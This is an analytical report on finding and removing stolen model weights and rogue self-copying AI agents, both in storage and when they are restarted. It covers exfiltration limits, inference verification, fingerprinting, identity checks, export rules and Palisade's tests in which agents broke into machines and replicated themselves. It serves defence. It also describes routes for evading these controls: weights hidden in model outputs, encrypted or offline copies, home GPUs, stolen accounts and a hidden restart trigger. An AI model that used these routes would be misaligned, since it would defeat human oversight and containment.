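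The commitment also helps Anthropic offer past models again, as it wants to be able to do. The company has already done so with Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. It has not promised to do the same for every other model.

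## Finding and removing copies while they are stored

Anthropic knows where it keeps its retired models, but defenders have to search for a copy that somebody stole or that an agent made. Such a copy is easier to deal with before anyone runs it, because while it is dormant it can't detect a search, move to another provider or make more copies. In the tests by Air and colleagues, running copies attacked more machines, so deleting one stored copy may save defenders from having to find several running ones later.

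Dormant copies also stay in storage long enough for defenders to search more than once. If each monthly search had a 10 per cent chance of finding a given copy, the chance of finding it within a year would be 72 per cent. This holds only if the searches are independent, and a provider that runs the same test on the same files every month will keep missing the same copies.

### Noticing the transfer

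Stealing weights over a network means moving a lot of data. Live Science reports in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that one model in Air and colleagues' tests took up about 119 GB. Experts told the site that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

Developers can slow the transfer as well as watch for it. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, so that security staff have time to notice and block unusual traffic. The table shows how long it would take to transfer 1.56 TB, the size of Kimi K3, at different speeds.

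| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move 1.56 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.5 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 35 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 14 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 145 days |

In Mandiant's data, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days. If transfers were limited to 10 megabits per second, defenders would have about an even chance of discovering a typical intruder before the last file left, even if the copying began on the first day. The limit takes the developer engineering time and delays staff who move large files for good reasons.

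A company that sells model output can't set the limit very low, because its servers may send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled one of those servers could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for this. A model's output is partly random, but running the same model with the same prompt and seed (the starting number for the random choices) should produce almost the same tokens. A separate, isolated server can repeat the calculation and flag answers that the model was unlikely to have produced. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it token by token.

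Chips and software also introduce small differences, which a thief can use to hide a little data. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited this hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take more than 300 days, and a free model might have caught up with it by then.

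A later detector produced no false alarms in tests on four models. The tests, reported in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), used 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each model and setting. The detector always caught attacks that ignored the seed, typically within 15 answers. Attacks that accounted for the seed were harder to catch, and the results depended on how fast the data leaked and which model the attacker used.

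Transfer monitoring protects only weights that somebody is guarding. It doesn't cover a backup that an employee carries out on a disk, and nobody has a reason to stop a download of public weights. An agent's state is also too small to stand out, at a few megabytes, or about the size of a photograph.

### Matching files against known weights

Once the files are in a cloud archive, the storage provider is best placed to look for them. The simplest method uses a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and different files almost never do. A developer could hash its unreleased weights and give the hashes to storage companies, which would compare them with hashes of their customers' files. Nobody could rebuild the weights from the hashes, so sharing them would be safe.

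Checking files as they arrive is cheap because providers already compute similar checksums to detect damaged uploads. Checking files already in an archive costs more because the provider has to read them back. At Amazon's bulk retrieval price, reading back Kimi K3 would cost about $4, and reading back an exabyte (a million terabytes) would cost about $2.5 million. Amazon's own costs are presumably lower.

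Exact matching fails if even one bit of the file changes. Holders often change files for ordinary reasons, such as to train the model further, compress it or save it in another format.

Researchers have developed fingerprints that survive many of these changes, mainly so that developers can prove somebody copied their model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, identifies further training as the main test of these fingerprints. Other tests include compressing the model, removing some of its weights and merging it with another model.

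Some of these fingerprints come directly from the stored numbers. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches the vectors it multiplies, and the related eigenvalues. Rearranging a matrix's rows or columns changes the file but not the singular values. In tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, the fingerprint stayed close to the original even after further training had badly damaged the model's performance.

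Other methods compare the internal computation of two models as they run. *FNF* (2026) reports that its method still recognised related models after changes that defeat direct comparison of the weights. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two fingerprints based on weights became less reliable on some models after heavy retraining, while the paper's own method stayed close to a perfect match. But these methods require the provider to run the suspect model. Loading a copy of Kimi K3 costs about $16 in rent, which is reasonable for one suspicious file but far too much for every large file in a cloud.

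None of these methods works on files encrypted with a key the provider doesn't have. For those files, the provider can see only their sizes, their dates and the account that owns them. It can't see copies kept on offline disks. Even unencrypted agent state is difficult to match, because defenders have no original to compare it with unless they have already seized another copy.

### What the search for abuse images has shown

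The closest working precedent is the search for images of child sexual abuse. Many companies compare uploads with lists of known images, using systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009. PhotoDNA computes a hash from an image's appearance, so it can recognise a picture even after somebody has resized it or saved it again. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States maintain the lists, and a company can use them without holding the images itself.

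The law on scanning is unsettled even for these images. The European Union's privacy rules restrict scanning by email and messaging services, which have relied on a temporary exemption. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, and ministers did not reinstate it until July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. It now lasts until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messaging apps, whose operators cannot read the messages.

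A plan to make scanning compulsory has stalled. Mondaq's *Chat Control* describes a 2022 proposal that would let a court or independent authority order a company to scan for abuse images for up to 24 months. In October 2025 Denmark, which was leading the member states' negotiations, proposed dropping these orders over concerns about privacy, security and the reliability of the technology.

Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026) reports on an open letter to the European Parliament from more than 800 scientists and researchers. They argued that current systems can't reliably detect even known abuse images among hundreds of millions of users, and that they produce many false positives and false negatives. Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known images and to material that users or trusted organisations had flagged.

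Scanning for weights would have a weaker legal and political case than scanning for abuse images, because possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries, whereas millions of people may lawfully keep model weights. Abuse images also circulate in many copies, so a list built from old cases helps to find new ones, but a thief may keep only one copy of a stolen model and never share it.

### A thousand false alarms for each find

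Rogue copies are probably very rare among stored files, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent ones. Let *p* be the share of stored objects that are rogue copies, *f* the share of innocent objects that the detector wrongly flags, and *d* the share of rogue copies that it finds. Then

False alarms per true find = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*dp*)

Suppose one in ten million stored objects is a rogue copy, and a detector finds every rogue copy but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other objects. In a cloud with ten billion objects, the detector would find 1,000 rogue copies and raise about a million false alarms, or 1,000 for each rogue copy.

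If an employee took ten minutes to rule out each false alarm, the work would take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for more than 80 people. At $50 an hour, each real copy found would cost about $8,300. A developer might pay that to recover a stolen model worth far more, but it would make no sense to pay it for a model that anyone can download.

A narrower search works much better:

| Search | False alarms per true find |
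|---|---|
| All objects, detector finds every rogue copy | 1,000 |
| All objects, detector finds half of them | 2,000 |
| Only large files, if one object in 1,000 is large and all the rogue copies are among them | 1 |
| All objects, with a second test that wrongly passes only one false alarm in 1,000 | 1 |

The large-file search would miss agent state. The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's, which is unlikely if both look for similar patterns. Exact hashes produce almost no false alarms, but they miss any copy that has changed.

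False alarms also hurt the people who own the files. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his sick son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. A provider that deleted files as soon as its detector flagged them could destroy a company's only backup, so it would be safer to freeze the files until somebody had checked them.

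### Looking at accounts instead of files

Storage providers can also check their customers' identities. An automated check of an identity document costs roughly a dollar or two, which is much less than the $18.50 a year that Amazon charges to archive Kimi K3 but more than many small customers spend. Checking only customers who store at least several hundred gigabytes would reduce the total cost. The provider would learn a customer's name and perhaps an address, but nothing about the files. Photographers and companies with large backups would have to be checked too. A thief could avoid the check by using the account of somebody who had already passed it.

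Identity records are most useful when investigators already have a lead, such as a payment or a seized key. Investigators with a legal order can make the provider hand over or freeze the account's files. In the United States, a provider can search its own systems if its terms of service allow it, but police generally need a warrant to read private files. Courts there disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a provider's software has matched by hash but no employee has viewed.

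The European proposal that Mondaq describes would separately let authorities order hosting companies to remove abuse images. A similar order for stolen weights would cost little to carry out once investigators had found the weights, although investigators would want to save evidence first. Orders can be slow when the account is in another country, and a thief with accounts in three countries may force investigators to go through three legal systems.

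Providers already remove some copies when they delete abandoned accounts, and they could also delete those accounts sooner. They can do this without looking at any files, using only the date of the last sign-in. If people abandon accounts at a steady rate, cutting Google's inactivity period from two years to one would halve the number of abandoned accounts that still hold files. The provider would save on storage, but some people would lose family photographs because they were ill, in prison or had forgotten a password. A shorter period would not affect accounts that somebody pays for or still signs in to.

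### Public weights and stolen weights

Deleting public weights achieves little, since the holder can download them again. Matching doesn't help much either, because nearly everyone who has a file from Kimi K3 is allowed to have it.

Modified versions of public models are almost as easy to replace. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. But in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, and many are still there.

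The Financial Times found something similar in May, according to The Insider. The creator of one tool for removing safeguards told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded over 13 million times in total. The newspaper's journalists modified a Meta model in less than ten minutes without special hardware. Removing such a model from a website may make it harder for casual users to find, but someone with the original weights can quickly make another.

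Stolen, unreleased weights have no public replacement. The developer has the original files, so it can compute whatever fingerprints the storage companies need. Because nobody outside the developer should have these files, every match outside its own systems deserves investigation.

However, the thief can make more copies and needs only one to survive. If defenders have a probability *q* of finding each of *n* copies, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding them all is *q*^*n*. With ten copies and a 90 per cent chance of finding each, defenders have a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten. To raise that to 90 per cent, they would need a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy.

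Removing most of the copies still helps, because stored copies also lapse. If each archive has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing in a year and nobody makes new copies, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of ten will survive for ten years. If defenders remove nine, the last one has only a 35 per cent chance. But removing most of the copies does not help against a thief who plans to run the model next week.

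### Whether anyone could remove every copy

Researchers who have studied the problem doubt that governments could completely remove an AI that had spread around the world. Their research mostly concerns systems that are still running, but some of the obstacles also apply to stored files.

The most detailed of these studies is Vermeer (2025), *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It considers three extreme measures that the United States might take at short notice. The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses to the ground and damage electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them. Damage depends partly on whether a device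 is switched on, so an unplugged disk might well survive. Vermeer warns that the AI might recover from backups while people had lost the power and communications they needed to fight it.

The second measure is to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate the root servers of its address system have their headquarters in the United States, but a capable AI might not need that system, and traffic has many alternative routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, because stored copies would survive offline and people would have to search for them without the internet.

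Only the third measure would search for copies and delete them. Governments would release a specialised "hunter/killer" AI to enter infected machines and remove the rogue system. No such tool exists, and Vermeer doubts that one could be autonomous enough to defeat a rogue AI while remaining under human control. The tool also couldn't reach a disconnected disk. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that preventing such a crisis is therefore especially important.

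Participants in RAND's crisis exercises were similarly pessimistic. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which participants advised the American president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. They were judging a scenario in which the agents had already spread, so their view provides little evidence about a single stolen copy in its first week.

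*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no single authority could enforce a shutdown everywhere once self-copying agents were loose. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that tools for recognising AI-written text might help to locate rogue systems, including ones on home computers. Those tools would not help to find a dormant copy, because it produces no text.

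Dormant copies are a central concern of *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026). The paper separates containment, which stops an AI from acting, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If governments restored networks and data centres after containment alone, surviving copies could start again. In Gruetzemacher's view, governments could be nearly certain of preventing this only by keeping the restrictions in place indefinitely or by replacing the computers and networks. Both would be so expensive that governments would probably avoid them unless the damage were already close to existential. This assessment isn't fully independent of RAND's, since Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it.

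Gruetzemacher also imagines an AI that hides parts of its weights on many home devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. The program restarts the AI when it finds signs that governments are lifting their restrictions. Defenders might never find the weights, but they could look for the program instead because, like any trigger, it has to keep running and hold working passwords.

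## Stopping an agent when it is run again

A program that monitors the news and waits can run on almost any computer, but a large model cannot. The companies that rent out accelerators or sell model output keep records of their customers, so defenders who act when the agent is run again don't need to know where its files were stored.

Far fewer companies rent out accelerators than store files. Sarı's price index covers 75 GPU providers, while anyone with a spare disk can keep a dormant copy. Running an agent also leaves more evidence than storing it. A GPU provider can record who started a machine, when, from which network address and whose payment card was charged. It can also measure how heavily the chips are used and how much data the machine sends. This evidence builds up as the agent runs, so defenders who miss the agent at first may still notice it hours later.

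Checks also add proportionally less to the cost of running an agent than to the cost of storing it. An automated identity check costs $2, which is 11 per cent of what Amazon charges to archive Kimi K3 for a year, but less than two minutes' rent on the 16 H200s that run it.

### What each control can see

The controls differ in how much they reveal about each kind of agent.

| Control | Large own-weights agent | Small own-weights agent | Hosted-model agent |
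|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check by a compute provider | who is renting a rack of chips | who is renting one chip | little, because any cheap computer can run the harness |
| Approval of GPU limits | a request for 16 linked chips | a request for one chip | nothing |
| Payment screening | about $1,770 a day | about $47 a day | about $52 a day at one step a minute |
| Revoking credentials | blocks new machines, but running ones continue | same | stops the agent at its next step if it has no other key |
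| Monitoring by a model provider | nothing | nothing | every prompt and answer |
| Shutdown on report | stops the agent if the hardware is rented | same | stops the agent at its next request |

A compute provider that checks a customer's identity still doesn't know what the customer's program does. Running a language model is one of the main reasons to rent these chips, so doing it isn't suspicious. But once a victim reports an attack, the provider can use the customer's name to look for that person's other accounts and refuse to open new ones.

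GPU limits take effect earlier, when a customer requests hardware. A request for two eight-chip machines from a new customer stands out, and the provider can ask what they are for. Waiting for the provider's decision also delays anyone who needs the hardware immediately. A request for one chip attracts much less attention.

Payment screening is also weak at catching small sums. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a requirement that the Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* discusses in arguing against identity rules for AI. Cloud customers rarely pay in cash, but the threshold gives a sense of scale. The large agent would spend $10,000 on rent in less than six days, the hosted-model agent in more than six months, and the small agent in seven months.

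Revoking a key stops anyone from using it again, but usually doesn't switch off machines already started with it. The provider or the account owner has to stop those separately. Access tokens issued earlier may also keep working until they expire.

Only the model provider sees what the agent is trying to do, because every step passes through its servers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that Claude had carried out most of the operation. The attackers had posed as a legitimate security company. Anthropic took about ten days after noticing the activity to establish its full extent, and banned accounts as it found them. Some companies that sell access to open-weight models may watch their customers less closely, and an agent banned by one of them can try another.

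A company can shut down an agent in response to a report only if somebody notices the harm. A victim who finds an attack in progress can give the attacking machine's network address to the company that owns the machine, which can then find the account using it. If the agent's harness runs on one company's computer and its model on another's, the victim's report may reach only the first. Stopping the harness halts the agent, but the saved state and the model key may still work elsewhere.

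### The American proposal on identity checks

The United States came close to requiring its cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose the rules, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal three years later as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rules would have applied to providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing and storage, and to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

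A second part of the proposal would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This part was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the 2021 order remained in force.

The Department of Commerce (2024) took comments on the rule until 29 April 2024, and several industry groups objected. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents companies that run internet infrastructure, expected the rule to harm its industry, users' privacy and ultimately national security. ITIF, an American technology think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that the measures would be ineffective.

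The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the department to separate the identity rules from those on AI. Rather than compulsory identity checks, it preferred "abuse deterrence programs", in which a provider looks for harmful activity and responds to it. The proposal let providers seek an exemption by running such a program. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study, conducted with an alliance of security companies, of how these programs could work.

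The Chamber is partly right about rogue agents, because a provider that watches for sudden GPU use or attacks on other networks can notice a thief whose stolen account has already passed an identity check. But this monitoring works only after the agent has done something visible, and an identity check can stop some customers before then.

The department appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, although its copy of the text dates from March 2025.

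The debate over identity checks has since widened from cloud companies to the whole AI industry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that checks may make sense in narrow cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems. It opposes broader rules, arguing that they would threaten privacy and speech and that regulators would struggle to separate risky security work from routine work. It wants governments to test alternatives first, including higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity. Stronger cybersecurity would help against any attacker, but higher penalties would not deter an agent running without an owner.

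### The chip rule of November 2026

The US government has gone further on a different problem, Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by renting chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

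The rule applies to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced American chips to such a data centre needs a licence. The threshold for a large amount of computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s.

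One agent on 16 H200s uses about 2 per cent of that, and its holder may have no connection with any of the listed countries. The rule could still help investigators because it gives data centres a reason to keep better records. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Data centres may also have to ask who their customers' customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the bureau expects suppliers to keep records of these checks.

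The rule may face a legal challenge. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough.

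That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the bureau license remote use of controlled technology and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Wise (2026) in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. The Senate had still not passed it in November, when NDTV Profit published *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

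Similar provisions may become law by another route. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last of the committee leaders involved agreed on 3 December to include three chip bills in the annual defence package. One, the AI Overwatch Act, includes limits on Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Both chambers still have to pass the package.

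The November rule also removed a control on stored copies. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a new export category for model weights. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changes little in practice.

### Europe, Britain and China

European Union law focuses on the security of cloud services and the behaviour of AI developers. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It also requires companies that register domain names to verify their customers' details, but does not require the same of companies that rent out computing. Under the Digital Services Act, hosting companies must give people a way to report illegal content and must deal with those reports promptly. This process suits a harmful file or website better than a running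 agent, whose code may be legal.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the people and companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, but if an agent has escaped its owner, there may be nobody to carry out those duties.

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 also require cloud companies to protect their services and report incidents. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend these duties to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computers.

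China has stricter identity requirements. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to verify the real identities of people who sign up for internet access, domain names and messaging, and to refuse service to anyone who won't comply. The Counter-Terrorism Law requires internet businesses more generally to check identities. Rules in force since January 2023 extend these checks to users of services that generate media with AI. These laws make it harder to open an anonymous account in mainland China, but they don't apply to someone who downloads Kimi K3 and runs it in another country.

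### Thresholds designed for training

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme under which American compute providers would check the identities of only their biggest customers. The government would set a threshold that covered developers of the most advanced models while exempting most other customers, and would adjust it as the technology changed.

Biden's executive order, issued the same autumn, set provisional thresholds for reporting large training runs. It covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations to train, on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These thresholds are suited to finding new and powerful models, but a single agent running an existing model uses far less computing. The next table shows how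 many times larger each threshold is than the amount of computing the two own-weights agents use.

| Threshold | Large agent, 16 H200s | Small agent, one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million units of processing performance (US chip rule) | 47 times | 2,400 times |
| 10²⁰ operations per second (US order, revoked) | 6,300 times | 320,000 times |
| 10²⁵ training operations (EU AI Act) | 1 million times | 2 million times |
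| 10²⁶ training operations (US order, revoked) | 10 million times | 20 million times |

The last two rows give the number of operations needed for a month of continuous output, at roughly two operations per token for each weight the model uses. The comparison makes the thresholds look more applicable than they are, because both laws count only the computing used to train a model.

Identity checks on customers who rent eight or more data-centre chips at once would cover the large agent and affect relatively few customers. Covering the small agent would mean checking everyone who rents even one chip, including students, hobbyists and small companies, so the objections about privacy and cost would apply to far more people.

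### Palisade's tests

The best evidence of how fast an own-weights agent can spread comes from Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade published the results of more than 1,000 experiments. In each, an agent started on a GPU machine that held a model's weights and a harness. The researchers prompted it to break into a second machine, obtain login details and set up a working copy there, and nobody helped it during the run.

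A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, so they copied the largest Qwen model. The table covers attacks on the first test target.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
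| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came out only nine months apart. Both companies have released stronger models since the tests, so these rates probably understate what the best models can do now. The rates are also imprecise. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 22 and 47 per cent.

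Refusals protected targets unevenly. The largest Qwen model refused 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 per cent against later ones.

Agents often moved the files but couldn't get the model working. Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights in 27 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 runs but produced a working copy in only six, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 35. Setting up the software has therefore been an obstacle to reactivation, but newer models are overcoming it.

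Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could keep replicating without their help. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. The agent broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain produced three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Renting all four machines for that time would cost about $26 at the median rates for November. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

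This was a single successful chain, so it doesn't show how often such chains succeed. If each attack succeeded 33 per cent of the time, as attacks on the first target did, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

The researchers deliberately made the targets weak. Each had one easy flaw and none of the protective layers a company would normally add. Login details were easier to find than on most real systems. The agents did not have to search for a target, and every target had a GPU that could run the model. Air and colleagues expect the main difficulty outside the laboratory to be finding vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs.

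The success rates are therefore a poor guide to the real internet. The time per copy is more informative because it depends partly on file size, network speed and software installation, which would be similar on a real machine. But breaking into a well-defended network could take much longer.

### Hours to respond

If each running copy makes one attempt an hour and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the expected number of copies after *t* hours is

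Copies = (1 + *p*)^*t*

If one in three attempts succeeds, one copy becomes about three after four hours, ten after eight and 1,000 after a day. If every attempt succeeds, there are 16 after four hours and 256 after eight. Both calculations assume an unlimited supply of weak machines with GPUs, so real growth would slow much sooner. Even so, a response that takes a day may be too late to contain an agent on the first machine.

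Companies usually take much longer than that to notice an intruder. Air and colleagues compared their copying times with a median detection time of 10 days from an older Mandiant report, and the latest median is 14 days. In that time, a chain as fast as Palisade's could produce about 375 copies one after another.

Defenders have more time to stop a large agent than a small one. The weights for the small reference case take about seven minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, so most of the hour is spent breaking in and setting up the software. Kimi K3 takes 3.5 hours to transfer at the same speed, and running it requires a rack of linked chips, which few victims own.

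An agent that runs on a hosted model can copy its few megabytes of state in seconds. But if the copies share one account, the model provider can stop them all by closing that account. So how fast the agent can copy itself matters less than whether it has keys for other providers.

A fast response has to be at least partly automatic. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-serving software and network scanning as possible signs of a copying agent. They warn that ordinary AI companies routinely transfer models and start GPU servers, and that the agents they studied didn't always use the same methods. A combination of signs would be more reliable than any single one. For example, a machine that has never run a model, receives 54 GB of weights and then starts scanning other networks deserves attention within minutes.

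Automatic shutdown can also hurt innocent customers, such as a hospital that has just installed its own model. As with flagged files, freezing the machine would be safer than deleting it. If the suspicion was right, investigators could then examine the agent's memory and keys.

### Cases the controls miss

An agent can run on privately owned hardware without a compute provider's approval. The small model can run on a gaming card at home, where the electricity company sees only a modest rise in consumption. Defenders would have to notice what the agent does to other people's systems and trace the connection. Location tracking for new chips would not help with a card that somebody already owns.

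Chip makers can impose conditions on the data centres that buy their chips without waiting for a new law. Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to customers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit. Eastland reports that Nvidia will also require specialist GPU cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where their chips are. Neither measure reveals what a chip is running.

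An agent on a short run, such as one lasting two hours, could finish before anyone reads an alert. In that case, only a check before the run or an automatic limit during it could stop the agent. Investigating afterwards is still worthwhile if the agent plans to run again, because closing the account and revoking its keys makes the next run harder.

If the agent runs on a stolen account, the provider sees an established customer doing more than usual, and the records identify the victim. The records are still useful because the provider can phone the victim and ask whether the machines are theirs.

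An agent is hardest to stop when an ordinary customer restarts it. An identity check won't catch someone who does so on purpose but has a real name, a valid card and a plausible reason for renting a GPU. It also won't catch a company that restarts an agent unknowingly, for example by restoring an old server from a backup. If the agent uses a hosted model, the provider may recognise harmful requests. If it runs its own weights, the first warning will probably come from network traffic or a victim.

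### Shut out of most GPUs

Some AI safety researchers think governments and companies could keep rogue agents away from most of the world's accelerators but would struggle to remove every agent. Large data centres are easy to locate, and their owners have strong reasons to control who uses them. To get thousands of accelerators, an agent would have to spend a lot of money or break into many systems, and either would leave evidence.

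Removing the last few agents would be harder because they need so little hardware and power. The 16 chips in the large case draw about 11 kilowatts, less than two home chargers for electric cars. Many GPUs are already privately owned, and rental companies differ in how carefully they check customers. At least one customer has reported renting 24 H100s, about as many as Kimi K3 needs, without an identity check. Agents in separate places could also use different accounts and providers, so finding one would not necessarily lead to the rest.

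Researchers who disagree reply that a larger group of agents leaves more traces, and that stopping payments for compute may be easier than stopping the crimes that fund them. Their argument is strongest for agents that try to grow and weaker for a small group that runs rarely and doesn't need more chips.

Even a tiny share of the world's AI chips could support many agents. Suppose there were ten million data-centre accelerators worldwide and rogue agents could use one in every 1,000. Those 10,000 chips, if they were H200s in suitable groups, could run 625 copies of Kimi K3. Renting the chips would cost about $34 million a month, so agents that had to pay the rent themselves would probably run short of money before chips.

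## Comparing the two points of intervention, with evidence from cybercrime

Defenders can search stored files for a dormant agent every month for years, but they may get only one chance to catch it being reactivated. To compare these interventions, they need to know how likely each is to catch the agent, how much each true find costs once false alarms are included, how easily the holder can replace what is removed, and how much harm the agent does before the intervention takes effect. Nobody has measured the first two for dormant AI agents, so every input to the calculations below is an assumption. The evidence on replacement is better, because researchers have recorded what happened after police and companies removed criminals' bank accounts, websites and infected computers.

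### The chance of catching a copy

Let *q* be the chance that a monthly search finds a given copy. If each month's result is independent of the others, then over *T* months

Chance of finding the copy = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*

If *q* is 0.1 per cent and the copy is stored for five years, searches have about a 6 per cent chance of finding it. The rate is low because the copy may be encrypted, offline or with a provider that never searches. A check that stops 30 per cent of reactivations is five times as likely to succeed, even if it runs only once. Searches would need almost 30 years to match that.

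This result depends heavily on *q*. If the searches found 0.6 per cent of copies a month, they would take five years to catch as many as the check. At 10 per cent a month, which might be possible for unencrypted weights whose developer has given storage companies the hashes, they would overtake the check in the fourth month. Defenders can also do both, which would catch 34 per cent of copies under the original assumptions.

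The next table changes the number of copies and attempts.

| Assumed situation | Storage searches (0.1% a month for five years) | Reactivation check (30% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, one attempt | 6% | 30% |
| Three copies, one attempt | 0.02% chance of finding all three | 30% |
| One copy, and a blocked holder tries up to three times | 6% | 3% chance of blocking all three attempts |
| One copy that has to restart ten times | 6% | 97% chance of blocking at least one restart |

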